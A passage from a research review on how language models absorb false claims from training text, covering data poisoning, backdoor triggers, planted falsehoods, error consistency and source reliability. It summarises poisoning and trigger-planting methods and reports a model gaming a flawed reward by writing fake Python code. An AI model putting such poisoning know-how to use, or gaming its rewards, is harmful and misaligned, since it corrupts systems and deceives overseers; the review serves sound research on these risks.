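Relations reached that level consistently once their subjects and answers had appeared together often enough, which on average meant about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The OLMo thresholds held at several points in training between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens, although a thousand co-occurrences are about fifty times as large a share of the smaller total as of the larger. This is good evidence from ordinary facts that the count matters more than the share.

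But a model can answer correctly without reaching the threshold. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in OLMo's training text, and only 44% of the edits worked. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five solved examples. A clean linear representation seems to require the thousand co-occurrences, but a correct answer can require far fewer, and presumably so can a false one.

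### Frequent facts forgotten, rare ones learned

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) tracked which facts a model learned and forgot during training. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on English Wikipedia alone. Software had marked the passages mentioning each person, place or thing, including those that used only "the team" or "he" instead of a name. Every 20,000 training steps, they tested the largest model on a set of questions. They counted a fact as learned if the model got it right after getting it wrong at the previous test, and as forgotten if the reverse happened.

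The model learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, as the exposure view predicts, but it also forgot frequent facts more often. The researchers report that it forgot 5.2% of the facts found in more than a thousand passages and learned 8% of those found in ten or fewer.

Some of this has a simple explanation. A model can forget only what it has learned, so it had more frequent facts to forget, and a single changed answer was enough to move a fact from one group to the other. Some rare "learned" facts may be lucky guesses, particularly when the question asks for a country or a religion. But Gottesman and colleagues also found that exposures differ in ways a simple count misses. The model learned the most new facts in the last 20,000 steps. Among the most frequent facts, those it got right had appeared more often in passages that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. A page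 that refers to Buffalo's football team as "they" for three paragraphs may teach a model less about the team than one explicit sentence would.

Competing claims are an unlikely cause of the forgetting, since the researchers chose Wikipedia partly because it contains so few contradictions.

The researchers also tested whether a false statement in the prompt could override what the model had learned. They put a sentence such as "The capital of France is Rome" in the prompt and then asked for the capital. The false statement was most likely to change the model's answer when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in its training text. Frequency therefore seems to affect how easily a prompt can change a learned answer, as well as whether the model learns the answer at all.

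### When unrelated text does dilute a claim

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence against the exposure view in *Hubble*, a study of memorisation. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into training text, up to 256 times each. They then trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with the same insertions. On nearly every test, the models trained on more text memorised the insertions less well, despite the same number of copies. The insertions' share of the corpus therefore mattered, even though the extra text was unrelated to them.

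The timing of the copies also mattered. The finished model had not memorised the material when all the copies came in the first quarter of training, but when they all came in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model trained on copies spread throughout. The gradual fading of the language-switching backdoor looks like a milder case of the same effect.

Souly and colleagues may have seen no dilution because they let model size grow with the corpus, while Wei and colleagues held it fixed. The backdoors in Souly and colleagues' study also worked so well that a moderate weakening might not have shown, whereas Wei and colleagues could detect small changes in how well a model predicted a passage.

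Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report an even sharper counterexample in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained a 70-million-parameter model on web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people, each with five details such as a birth date and an employer. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, the model recalled almost nothing, even after a very long run in which each person appeared about 3,000 times. At 40%, it learned a good number of them in a run one-sixteenth as long, with only about 400 exposures to each person. The model learned more from fewer exposures because biographies made up a larger share of its training data.

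Their explanation is that models have limited capacity. If a biography makes up too small a share of the training data, using capacity to memorize it is never worthwhile, and longer training doesn't help because the proportions stay the same. They also find that the minimum share needed for memorization falls as models grow.

This may account for part of the gap between biographies and backdoors. The biographies contain 1.6 million arbitrary details about the 320,000 people, and each detail helps to predict only the sentences about one person. A gibberish trigger is a single rule that helps to predict every poisoned document, so even a network with little spare capacity would tend to retain it. A typical false claim probably falls between the two, because it takes little capacity to store but also does little to improve the model's predictions.

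### A trigger has no rivals

The main objection to applying the backdoor results to false claims comes from the balance view. A trigger has no competing text, so the support ratio stayed at 100% while Souly and colleagues varied the corpus share. Their result is strong evidence that share doesn't decide the outcome, but a supporter of the balance view would have predicted the same constant effect.

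Their failures are harder for the balance view to explain. A hundred uncontradicted documents had no effect, so even an unopposed claim needs some minimum number of exposures to have one.

Unlike a unique trigger, a false claim about a familiar subject can be contradicted by other documents in the corpus. Suppose 250 documents say that a certain houseplant cures migraine and 1,000 say that it doesn't, a support ratio of 20%. In a corpus ten times as large, with the same 250 false documents, there would be about 10,000 denials and the ratio would be 2.4%. On the exposure view, the model should give the false answer as often as before, while on the balance view it should do so about an eighth as often. Experiments with unique triggers therefore can't show which view is right.

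Adding clean text can even make a trigger more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the poisoned share fell from 100% to under 5%, but 72% of the model's replies to prompts that mentioned Michael were now in German.

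Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the model cannot learn from those lists alone which of them goes with German. The ordinary lists contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the only cue. Dilution therefore offers little protection against a trigger, but only because the added text lacks the trigger. When the team took the name out of the poisoned lists, the effect disappeared.

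The experiment also counts against the exposure view. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no ordinary ones among them, produced German in at most 4% of replies. At least in fine-tuning, the contrast with other text affected the replies far more than the extra exposures did.

Some false claims do resemble triggers. If a few hundred pages accuse an obscure person of a crime and almost nothing else mentions that person, the name works much like a unique string, and the backdoor results may apply fairly directly. For claims that other text contradicts, the closest of these experiments is Zhang and colleagues' test of a fourth kind of poison, which used no trigger. They planted fifty false comparisons, such as the claim that California is larger than Texas, along with fifty preferences between products. The models shifted towards the planted answers, even on wordings they hadn't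 seen, and the shift survived post-training. But the researchers tried this only at 0.1% of the corpus, which is 100 million tokens. If they divided those evenly, each of the hundred items got about a million tokens, more than twice what Souly and colleagues needed to install a backdoor. Enough repetition can evidently outweigh the truth in the rest of the corpus, but the experiment doesn't show how little repetition is enough. Planted medical claims, which genuine medical text contradicts, are a better test of that.

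## The view that the consistency of the error decides

On the consistency view, the agreement among false documents matters most, whereas the balance and exposure views consider only how many there are. People who make mistakes independently tend to make different ones, so no single wrong answer gains much support, while everyone who gets the answer right writes the same thing. If the mistakes all follow one false rule, the truth loses this advantage, because a model can learn that rule about as easily as the true one.

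### Sixty wrong answers out of a hundred

Suppose 100 passages answer the same question and 60 of them are wrong. If all 60 give the same wrong answer, a frequency-matching model assigns it a probability of 60%, and greedy decoding returns it. If the 60 are spread evenly over twelve wrong answers, each gets 5%, and greedy decoding returns the correct answer, which has 40%. With sampling, 60% of the answers are wrong in both cases.

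More generally, let ε be the fraction of passages that are wrong, spread evenly over s different wrong answers. The truth is the most likely single answer as long as

1 − ε > ε/s, which is the same as ε < s/(s + 1)

The threshold is 50% with one possible wrong answer and 90% with nine. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) derives the same thresholds for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its experiments, small neural networks trained on artificial data lost accuracy at about these thresholds. But when the wrong labels were concentrated on particular kinds of input, accuracy dropped significantly with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. Errors can outnumber correct labels for one kind of input even if they are rare overall.

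A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so everyone who gets it wrong gives the same answer. The disputed medical claims behind the support ratios concerned yes-or-no questions.

### Earlier work on wrong labels

Early evidence that networks tolerate scattered errors came from image classifiers. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network still reached 91% accuracy, although the correct label was only slightly more common than each wrong one. A random label is right a tenth of the time, so of every 101 labels for a given digit, about 11 were correct and about 10 went to each of the nine wrong digits. The networks also learned when the wrong labels favoured certain digits, provided the correct label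 remained slightly more common than any wrong one.

The networks did need more correct examples as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, they needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels per correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. The correct answer's lead therefore wasn't all that mattered, which fits the exposure view. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) later proved that, with enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy at any rate of evenly spread noise below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of categories.

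Models that generate sequences can benefit in the same way. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a 50-million-parameter model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. When the model almost always chose its most likely move, it played at a rating of about 1,500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is often better than any one player's choice. The team proved that, under their assumptions, a model that samples from its learned probabilities can't outperform the best player in its data, because it reproduces the blunders at their original rate. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the team links to less variety in the games. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that the method works as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated.

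Frequency matching and a decoding method that picks the most likely answer are enough to explain these results. A stronger form of the consistency view is that training itself moves probability away from scattered errors, so that the model gives the truth a higher probability than its frequency in the text.

### One correct solution and one wrong one

Krestnikov tested this stronger form by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 computer-generated problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing in the text marked which was which.

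One version of the corpus contained random errors, each a plausible slip at a random step. The other contained coherent errors, which followed one false rule for each type of problem. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x correctly simplifies to 2x + 15. A random error might be a mistake in the final subtraction, giving 2x + 11. A false rule might be to multiply only the first term in a bracket, which gives 2x + 5 here and a predictable wrong answer to every similar problem.

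A model that matched frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability in both versions. To see whether the models departed from this, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced for a problem and calculated the aggregate share:

aggregate share = p(correct) / [p(correct) + the sum of p over all possible wrong solutions]

Comparing the correct solution with only one wrong solution makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a problem has ten possible errors and the model can't predict which one the corpus contains. If the model matches the corpus frequencies, it gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. Compared with any single wrong solution, the correct one has 50/55 of the probability, or 91%, so it always ranks higher. But the ten wrong solutions together also have a probability of 50%, so the model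 doesn't favor the truth overall.

A second corpus included each problem only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. On this corpus, the smallest model preferred the correct solution in 76.3% of pairwise comparisons, but its aggregate share was 50.2%.

### A modest preference, and only against random errors

The table gives the correct solution's aggregate share for each model size, averaged over four training runs.

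| Parameters | Random errors, two solutions per problem | Random errors, one solution per problem | Coherent errors, one solution per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

At 86 million parameters, the truth gains about nine points against random errors on both corpora. On the main corpus, with two solutions per problem, the smaller models show no preference for the truth, although it won 72% to 89% of their pairwise comparisons.

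A model that can't do the mathematics spreads its probability over many wrong solutions whatever its training text contains, so the very low figures don't mean that small models prefer falsehood. Krestnikov checked this on a related set of problems, using models trained only on correct solutions. The correct answer's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The smaller models could therefore have a small preference for the truth that the measurements don't show.

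The correct solution held between 43.5% and 48.8% against coherent errors on the main corpus. Most of the shortfall from 50% is probably because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and a solution loses a little probability with every character an imperfect model has to predict. The range was 46.7% to 49.3% on problems where both solutions had the same length, and 49.3% to 49.9% on the second corpus.

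Krestnikov also had the models solve 500 problems by greedy decoding. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained with coherent errors, and there was a gap at every size. This measure is the closest to what a user would see. It reflects the scattering of random errors as well as any real preference for the truth, because a correct answer can come first just because the wrong ones split the remaining probability.

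### Whether the model can predict the error

In another experiment, Krestnikov varied how predictable the errors were. He made each wrong answer by adding an offset to the correct product, and the way he chose the offset for each problem differed between corpora. He trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on new problems. A model that matched frequencies would score between 50% and about 51%.

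| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Aggregate share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a fixed rule that no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the same false rule every time | 49.3–50.7% |
| By the sum of two or three digits (two smallest sizes only) | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one digit in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

The second row is the most informative. Its errors followed an exact rule, based on the sum of all the numbers in the problem, but the models never learned the rule, and the result was about the same as with random errors. The result therefore depends on whether the model can predict the error from the question, not on whether a rule produced it.

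The rules don't have to be consistent with each other either. In another test with the smallest model, every addition came out one too high and every subtraction two too low, so the two operations no longer undid each other. The model still preferred the correct solution in only 49% of pairs.

The bottom row is only weak evidence that the models favoured the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still scored 65% against the specific wrong answer that the rule selected. The rest of the false probability was on other offsets. These models may simply have spread probability over more answers when multiplying, but Krestnikov kept only probability ratios, which aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

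### When the false rule is more common, or less

Krestnikov also varied the proportions of correct and coherently wrong solutions, using the smallest model and pairwise comparisons. The comparisons are fair here because each problem has only one possible wrong solution.

| Correct / wrong solutions in the corpus | Pairs in which the model preferred the false one |
|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 53% |
| 40 / 60 | 72% |
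| 30 / 70 | 85% |
| 20 / 80 | 90% |

He did not train on mixtures in which a coherent falsehood was in the minority, but the same figures suggest the likely result. When the true rule appeared in 20% of solutions, the model preferred it in only a tenth of pairs. The training loss does not depend on whether text is true, so a false rule at 20% should do about as well, and one at 40% should be preferred in a little over a quarter of pairs. A false rule that appears in 1% of the text on its subject should almost never be the model's first choice, though sampling could still produce it occasionally.

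Coherence therefore removes a disadvantage for false claims but doesn't make up for their rarity. When errors are coherent, the balance of claims determines what a model asserts, as the balance view predicts.

Random errors had less effect than their frequency would predict. When each problem appeared with one correct solution and four randomly wrong ones, frequency matching would have given the correct solution a 20% share, but its share was 36% in two runs at 86 million parameters. On problems with solutions of equal length, its share was 31%. A support ratio that counts all wrong answers together would therefore overstate the danger from random errors.

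A coherent error can be rare in the whole corpus but common in text on its own subject. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), on errors in datasets compiled from scientific papers, describes two ways this happens. A unit convention is misread the same way in every paper that uses it, or a wrong value spreads from paper to paper through citations. Independent errors fall outside the cluster of correct values, but a repeated error can become the majority in its area. No purely statistical method can then distinguish it from the truth, so a checker needs either the physics or a record of where each value came from. A language model trained to predict those papers would have the same problem.

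### The compression explanation

The first version of *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, released in March 2026, offered an explanation based on compression. Training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to finding a short code for it. One true rule summarises thousands of correct solutions, whereas a model has to store scattered errors one by one. If training favours whatever compresses best, a model's preference for the truth should grow as the false system becomes harder to describe.

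An experiment with several false rules seemed to confirm this. One of the rules was picked at random for each problem in the corpus. The true answer won 46.6% of pairwise comparisons when there was one rule and 88.3% when there were ten. But ten rules produce up to ten wrong answers per problem, which inflates pairwise scores. When Krestnikov calculated the aggregate share, it fell from 47.9% with one rule to 38.7% with ten.

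He then built a false rule that needed 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, while its aggregate share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. He withdrew the claims that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system, that the effect appears at every model size, and that coherent errors do better than chance. He still offers compression as an interpretation, but not as a measured result.

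The simplest rule in that last experiment is the one exception to Krestnikov's main finding. It was a single false rule with one constant, so the truth's aggregate share should have been about 50%. The share was instead 55.6% at 86 million parameters and between 57.5% and 63.0% at the smaller sizes. Some learnable false rules are evidently at a disadvantage, and Krestnikov leaves open which property of a rule is responsible.

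### Models can memorise scattered errors

Scattered errors don't always disappear from a model's answers. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had random wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. Unlike Krestnikov's main corpus, the training data didn't also include correct answers to the sums with wrong answers.

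Early in training, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the 5% of sums that had wrong answers in the training data, because it had learned to add from the other 95%. Later it memorised the wrong answers, and by the end it reproduced almost all of them while being almost perfect on new sums. The researchers could often still read off the correct digit halfway through the network, before later layers replaced it with the memorised one.

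A model can repeat a wrong answer that follows no pattern, but it tends to do so only for the exact question that answer was paired with in training. A false rule would also change the model's answers to sums it had never seen.

A network can absorb only a limited amount of noise without harm. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, showed that networks trained on partly corrupted modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, could memorise the wrong answers and still solve new problems perfectly. Common training techniques that discourage memorisation made the networks ignore the errors instead. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, raised the share of random answers to 80%. Their networks did badly on new problems, but the correct rule was still present in the weights. Keeping only the strongest repeating pattern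 in each neuron's weights made accuracy nearly perfect.

These networks trained on the same examples many times, up to 200,000 times in Liu and Lu's experiments. A model that trains on a stray error once or twice in a web-sized corpus has far less opportunity to memorise it.

### Random and systematic errors in rewards

Reinforcement learning shows a similar contrast. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on decimal sums with a program that rewarded correct answers, and introduced mistakes into the rewards. Random mistakes mostly slowed learning. When the program also rewarded any reply containing the word "python", a model learned to write fake Python code with made-up results, and its accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the structure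 of the errors matters more than their rate.

But consistency alone did not cause the damage. When the program consistently rejected correct answers in one format, the model learned to avoid that format and then recovered. The mechanism also differs from pretraining, where the number of false documents stays the same whatever the model learns. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the text that earns the reward, so it can generate more and more of whatever the program wrongly accepts.

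### From algebra to ordinary text

Krestnikov worked alone, with models trained almost entirely on synthetic mathematics. Even the largest model is small by current standards. The preference for truth over random errors may also depend on the network's design. A model built like GPT-2, with 413 million parameters, had an aggregate share of only 51.2%, while a model of almost the same size with a newer design reached 56.8%.

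He also tested real text by replacing names, places and dates in Wikipedia paragraphs. When he made the same substitutions throughout, the models preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not filter out a consistent falsehood here either. When he made the substitutions at random, there were too many possible false paragraphs to add up, and he draws no conclusion. Only the finding about coherent errors therefore has any support on ordinary prose.

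Many facts don't follow from a rule. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthplace from other people's birthplaces, so an error about it is coherent only in that the documents repeat the same wrong town. For such facts, the consistency view amounts to counting each wrong answer separately.

A false claim may be at a disadvantage, even if it is coherent, when its consequences conflict with the rest of the text. Krestnikov added steps to some problems to check a result against another kind of calculation, so that the false rules led to visible contradictions. The smallest model then preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2% without the checks, and the largest of the original models did so in 60.5%. He measured only pairwise comparisons here, which may exaggerate the effect. If the effect is real, a false rule in chemistry or accounting, where results are repeatedly checked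 in other text, should be harder for a model to adopt than a wrong birthplace that nothing else in the corpus depends on.

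## The view that the source decides

In Krestnikov's corpora, nothing marked which solutions were wrong, but text on the web usually carries some sign of who wrote it. A page from a public health agency differs from one on a conspiracy site in vocabulary, spelling and the other claims on it. On the source view, a model learns from such signs which kinds of writer are usually right. If a rare falsehood appears only on unreliable-looking pages, the model learns to associate it with such pages and rarely asserts it elsewhere.

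### How the likely writer changes the answer

Suppose that 80 of 100 passages on a question come from medical sites, which are right 95% of the time, and 20 come from a forum that is right 30% of the time. A model that can tell the two apart should predict

p(true answer | question) = sum over sources of p(source | question) × p(true answer | source, question)

If the wording of the question gives no hint about the source, the probability of the true answer is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82, which is also the share of true answers across all the passages. If the wording is typical of the forum, so that the model assigns the forum a probability of 70%, the probability of the true answer falls to 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.495.

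This is still frequency matching, but with the passages grouped by writer. It would explain why support for the disputed medical claims tripled when the question assumed the claim was true. A stronger version of the source view is that the model learns less from unreliable documents, so their claims affect its answers less even when the question is neutral.

### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed a way a model could separate truth from falsehood without anyone labelling either, in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They call each source of text, such as the BBC, an agent. No agent is right about everything, so a model needs some way to connect agents who are truthful on different subjects. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it groups them by features their text has in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and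 they call such a group a persona. They hypothesize that models infer a truthful or untruthful persona from the context and write accordingly, and that models can do this only if the truthful agents in the training text have features in common.

If the first part is right, a model's persona should be set before it starts to answer. The team gave questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, to Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each question, and trained a linear classifier on half of the questions to predict from that activity whether the answer would be truthful. On the other half, the classifier's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, peaked at about 65% in layer 17, modestly better than guessing. The score rose as the model processed more of the question, and activity from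 the end of the answer gave only slightly better predictions.

Joshi and colleagues think the classifier probably detected the style of the question or a false assumption in it. It might also have detected that some topics are harder for Alpaca than others, but the classifier did better than guessing within five of the six largest topic categories.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164, which concerned unrelated facts. They also tested it on 83 questions from another set of misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

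| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic grader | TruthfulQA, human graders | Other misconceptions, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| Truthful answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| Untruthful answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 24% | 15% | 45% |

A quarter as much training data worked about as well, which suggests that fine-tuning brought out something the model already had. But many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so the model may have learned to contradict the question. On the other misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score by five points, which is within the margin of error of about ten. The drop after untruthful fine-tuning was much larger than that margin.

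### Agents that do arithmetic

The second part of the hypothesis is about the training text, so Joshi and colleagues built an artificial corpus in which they could control which agents were truthful. Each line contained an agent's name and an equation. Every operator had two interpretations, one of which they labelled true. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under the true interpretation and 1 under the false one. Truthful agents used the true interpretation at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents used it at most 20% of the time. They trained a four-layer network from scratch on these lines.

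There were seven agents, A to G, and four operators. In the training data, A, B and C used all four operators, but D to G used only the first three. D was untruthful on all three, G was truthful on all three, and E and F were in between. In one corpus, A and B were truthful throughout and C was untruthful, so the truthful agents formed a recognisable group. In the other, A, B and C were each truthful on two operators, with little overlap, so there was no such group.

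When there was a truthful group, the model extended G's truthfulness and D's untruthfulness to the fourth operator. Without one, its answers followed no clear pattern over ten repetitions, though it tended to answer falsely for G because the agent that most resembled G in the training data was wrong about the fourth operator. In a related experiment with four agents and 8 to 20 operators, linear classifiers also predicted truthfulness on new operators better when the truthful agents formed a group.

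The false answers remained in the network. Just before the model answered for any of the agents D to G, a linear classifier could identify the true answer in at least 92% of cases, and another could identify the false one in at least 79%. Classifiers for the answer to an unrelated operation were right less than 50% of the time. The model had apparently computed both answers and then selected the one that fit the agent. If large models do the same, a falsehood from an unreliable source remains available whenever the context resembles that source.

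An interpretation in this experiment is "true" only because the researchers labelled it so. Agents who shared one false system would give the model the same kind of pattern to learn, much as coherent errors do. The model had also seen A and B use the true version of the fourth operator. Joshi and colleagues point out that, if their hypothesis is right, a model could not be truthful in contexts where its training text contains no true statements. So if nobody has contradicted a rare falsehood, its source may make the model less likely to repeat it but can't supply the right answer.

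Besides style, a model may use a source's other false statements as a sign that it is unreliable. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, small networks learned to distinguish true from false statements without any stylistic clues, using only the tendency of falsehoods to appear together. They memorised the facts in about 1,000 batches but began to encode truth only after about 7,500. Nearby falsehoods also affected Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text. When asked which language a person speaks, it assigned the right answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. A page that gets familiar facts wrong may therefore lower a model's confidence in the rest of the page, even if the page is well written.

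### Newspapers against novels

Joshi and colleagues studied how context determines which answer a model gives. *Formality is Favored* tests the stronger version of the source view by examining which claim a model gives a higher probability when the question doesn't point to a source. For this paper, researchers invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of five details, such as a birth date and an employer. For each person, they wrote five passages presenting one set in one style and five presenting the other set in another style, and fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on all of them. They measured how often the model gave a short, plain sentence stating a detail from one set a higher probability than a sentence stating the conflicting detail from the other.

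Newspaper style also beat social media in 61% of tests and did no better or worse than scientific reports. Correct spelling beat poor spelling in 60% of tests. The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test sentences were written like a novel, so it didn't come from a match between the test and the training passages. It varied with the kind of fact, from 80% for birth dates to 55% for employers. Pythia-6.9B preferred newspapers to social media in 77% of tests, and among the Pythia models the preference grew with size.

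To find out where such preferences come from, the researchers put the names of made-up newspapers at the start of some biographies. For one set of people, additional passages with no named source mostly agreed with one group of newspapers. For another set, the two groups contradicted each other and there was no further evidence. In those cases, the model favoured the group that the unsourced passages had agreed with more often for the first set, and its preference grew as that agreement became more lopsided. When the passages agreed equally with both groups, the model had almost no preference.

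The same treatment changed the model's stylistic preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when the rest of the data agreed equally with both, and reversed when it agreed with novels over newspapers by nine to one. The model evidently favoured whichever kind of text agreed with the rest of its data, rather than formality itself, so its choice between them on one question depended partly on the claims in its data about other questions.

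### Sources that prove reliable

A pretrained model already has associations with sources such as newspapers and novels. To avoid these, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used two random strings of letters as the "sources". They gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions, each made up of a source string, an alias and a name such as Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions from one source always matched the answers, and those from the other never did.

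In a second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, split equally among the reliable source, the unreliable source and a new one. The model had no further evidence about which definitions were right, yet it later answered questions better about aliases defined by the reliable source than about those defined by the unreliable one. The training loss was almost identical for these two sources, so the model had learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well but made more use of those from the reliable source. This roughly fits the source view.

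The effect was small. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and weakened with larger training batches, although the models also did worse overall with those batches. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did best on definitions from the new source, which is hard to explain because that source had no track record. On that test, extra trust in the reliable source can't alone explain the gap between the two known sources.

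The effect was also weaker on one kind of test, and absent on another, when the source came after the definition. *Formality is Favored* similarly reports that a model's internal activity separated the two groups of newspapers only if their names came before the biography. A disclaimer may therefore have less effect at the bottom of a page than at the top.

*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar test on the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters. Two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. For 40 of them, further text without a named source confirmed one of the descriptions, and the researchers tested the model on the other 20. The model recalled the more reliable outlet's description in 98% of tests when that outlet had been right every time, and in 92% when it had been right 75% of the time. When the outlets were equally reliable,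 the figure was 60%, close to an even split. Both outlets had described every chatbot, so exposure to the two descriptions can't explain the difference.

All of these experiments used fine-tuning, but training on much more text has also given some evidence that models can use a document's origin. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that putting each page's web address before its text improved models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters. Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes showed that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them, while labels for each page's quality made no noticeable difference. But these general improvements don't show that a model discounts false claims from unreliable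 sites, and ordinary pretraining text often lacks an address.

*Physics of Language Models*, an earlier study, is more relevant to the question of rare facts. Its 2024 instalment on knowledge capacity describes models that stored much less useful knowledge when seven-eighths of their training data was junk. Putting a special token, comparable to a site's name, in front of the useful text recovered part of the loss. But as Krasheninnikov and colleagues note, "useful" here meant that the text covered subjects that came up often, not that it was more accurate.

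### A falsehood in a trusted style

If models learn more from text that looks reliable, they should be more likely to repeat a false claim that appears in such text. A mistake in a scientific paper would then be more dangerous than the same mistake on a forum, and someone who wanted to spread a falsehood could do so more effectively by imitating a newspaper.

The biographies support this to a limited extent. Models favored the newspaper version of an invented person's life more often, even though neither version was true. In a more direct test by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the reliable source was wrong 5% of the time and the unreliable source was right 5% of the time. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model showed that it had learned the reliable source's wrong definitions better than the unreliable source's right ones, even though other training text contradicted the wrong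 definitions and supported the right ones. A source's record of accuracy can apparently lead a model to learn a false statement despite contrary evidence, at least in a small artificial dataset.

*Believe It or Not* found a much weaker effect of source in a larger model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. They then rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, fictional ones, or nobody. The choice of source made no difference to how far the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced adoption somewhat, but mainly on a test that used highly technical language. That rewriting also made the documents more generic. Adoption depended more on how directly the documents stated the claim and how consistent they were with one another.

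That result doesn't rule out an effect of the source on rare claims. Models typically began to adopt the false claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so at 40,000 a famous name may have made little further difference. None of these studies planted a few false documents in a pretraining corpus and varied only their apparent source.

### Sources in the prompt

Most tests on recent models put the source in the prompt, which shows how a trained model uses a source but not how it learned from one. In a *Lancet Digital Health* study of 20 models, reported in Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), mistakes in realistic hospital discharge notes misled the models more often than mistakes in social media conversations. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers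 to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible source's claim was enough to reverse this preference. If training works similarly, many copies of a claim on poor sites could outweigh one good source, as the balance and exposure views predict.

Models also differ in how much they respond to a stated level of reliability. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma adopted a source's wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as right 20% of the time, and 58.6% of the time when the stated figure was 90%. GPT-5.4's rate barely changed. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that Gemma and Qwen moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt described its source as never right. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), an unreliable document influenced up to 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries despite an instruction to ignore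 it, and no tested model excluded such material entirely.

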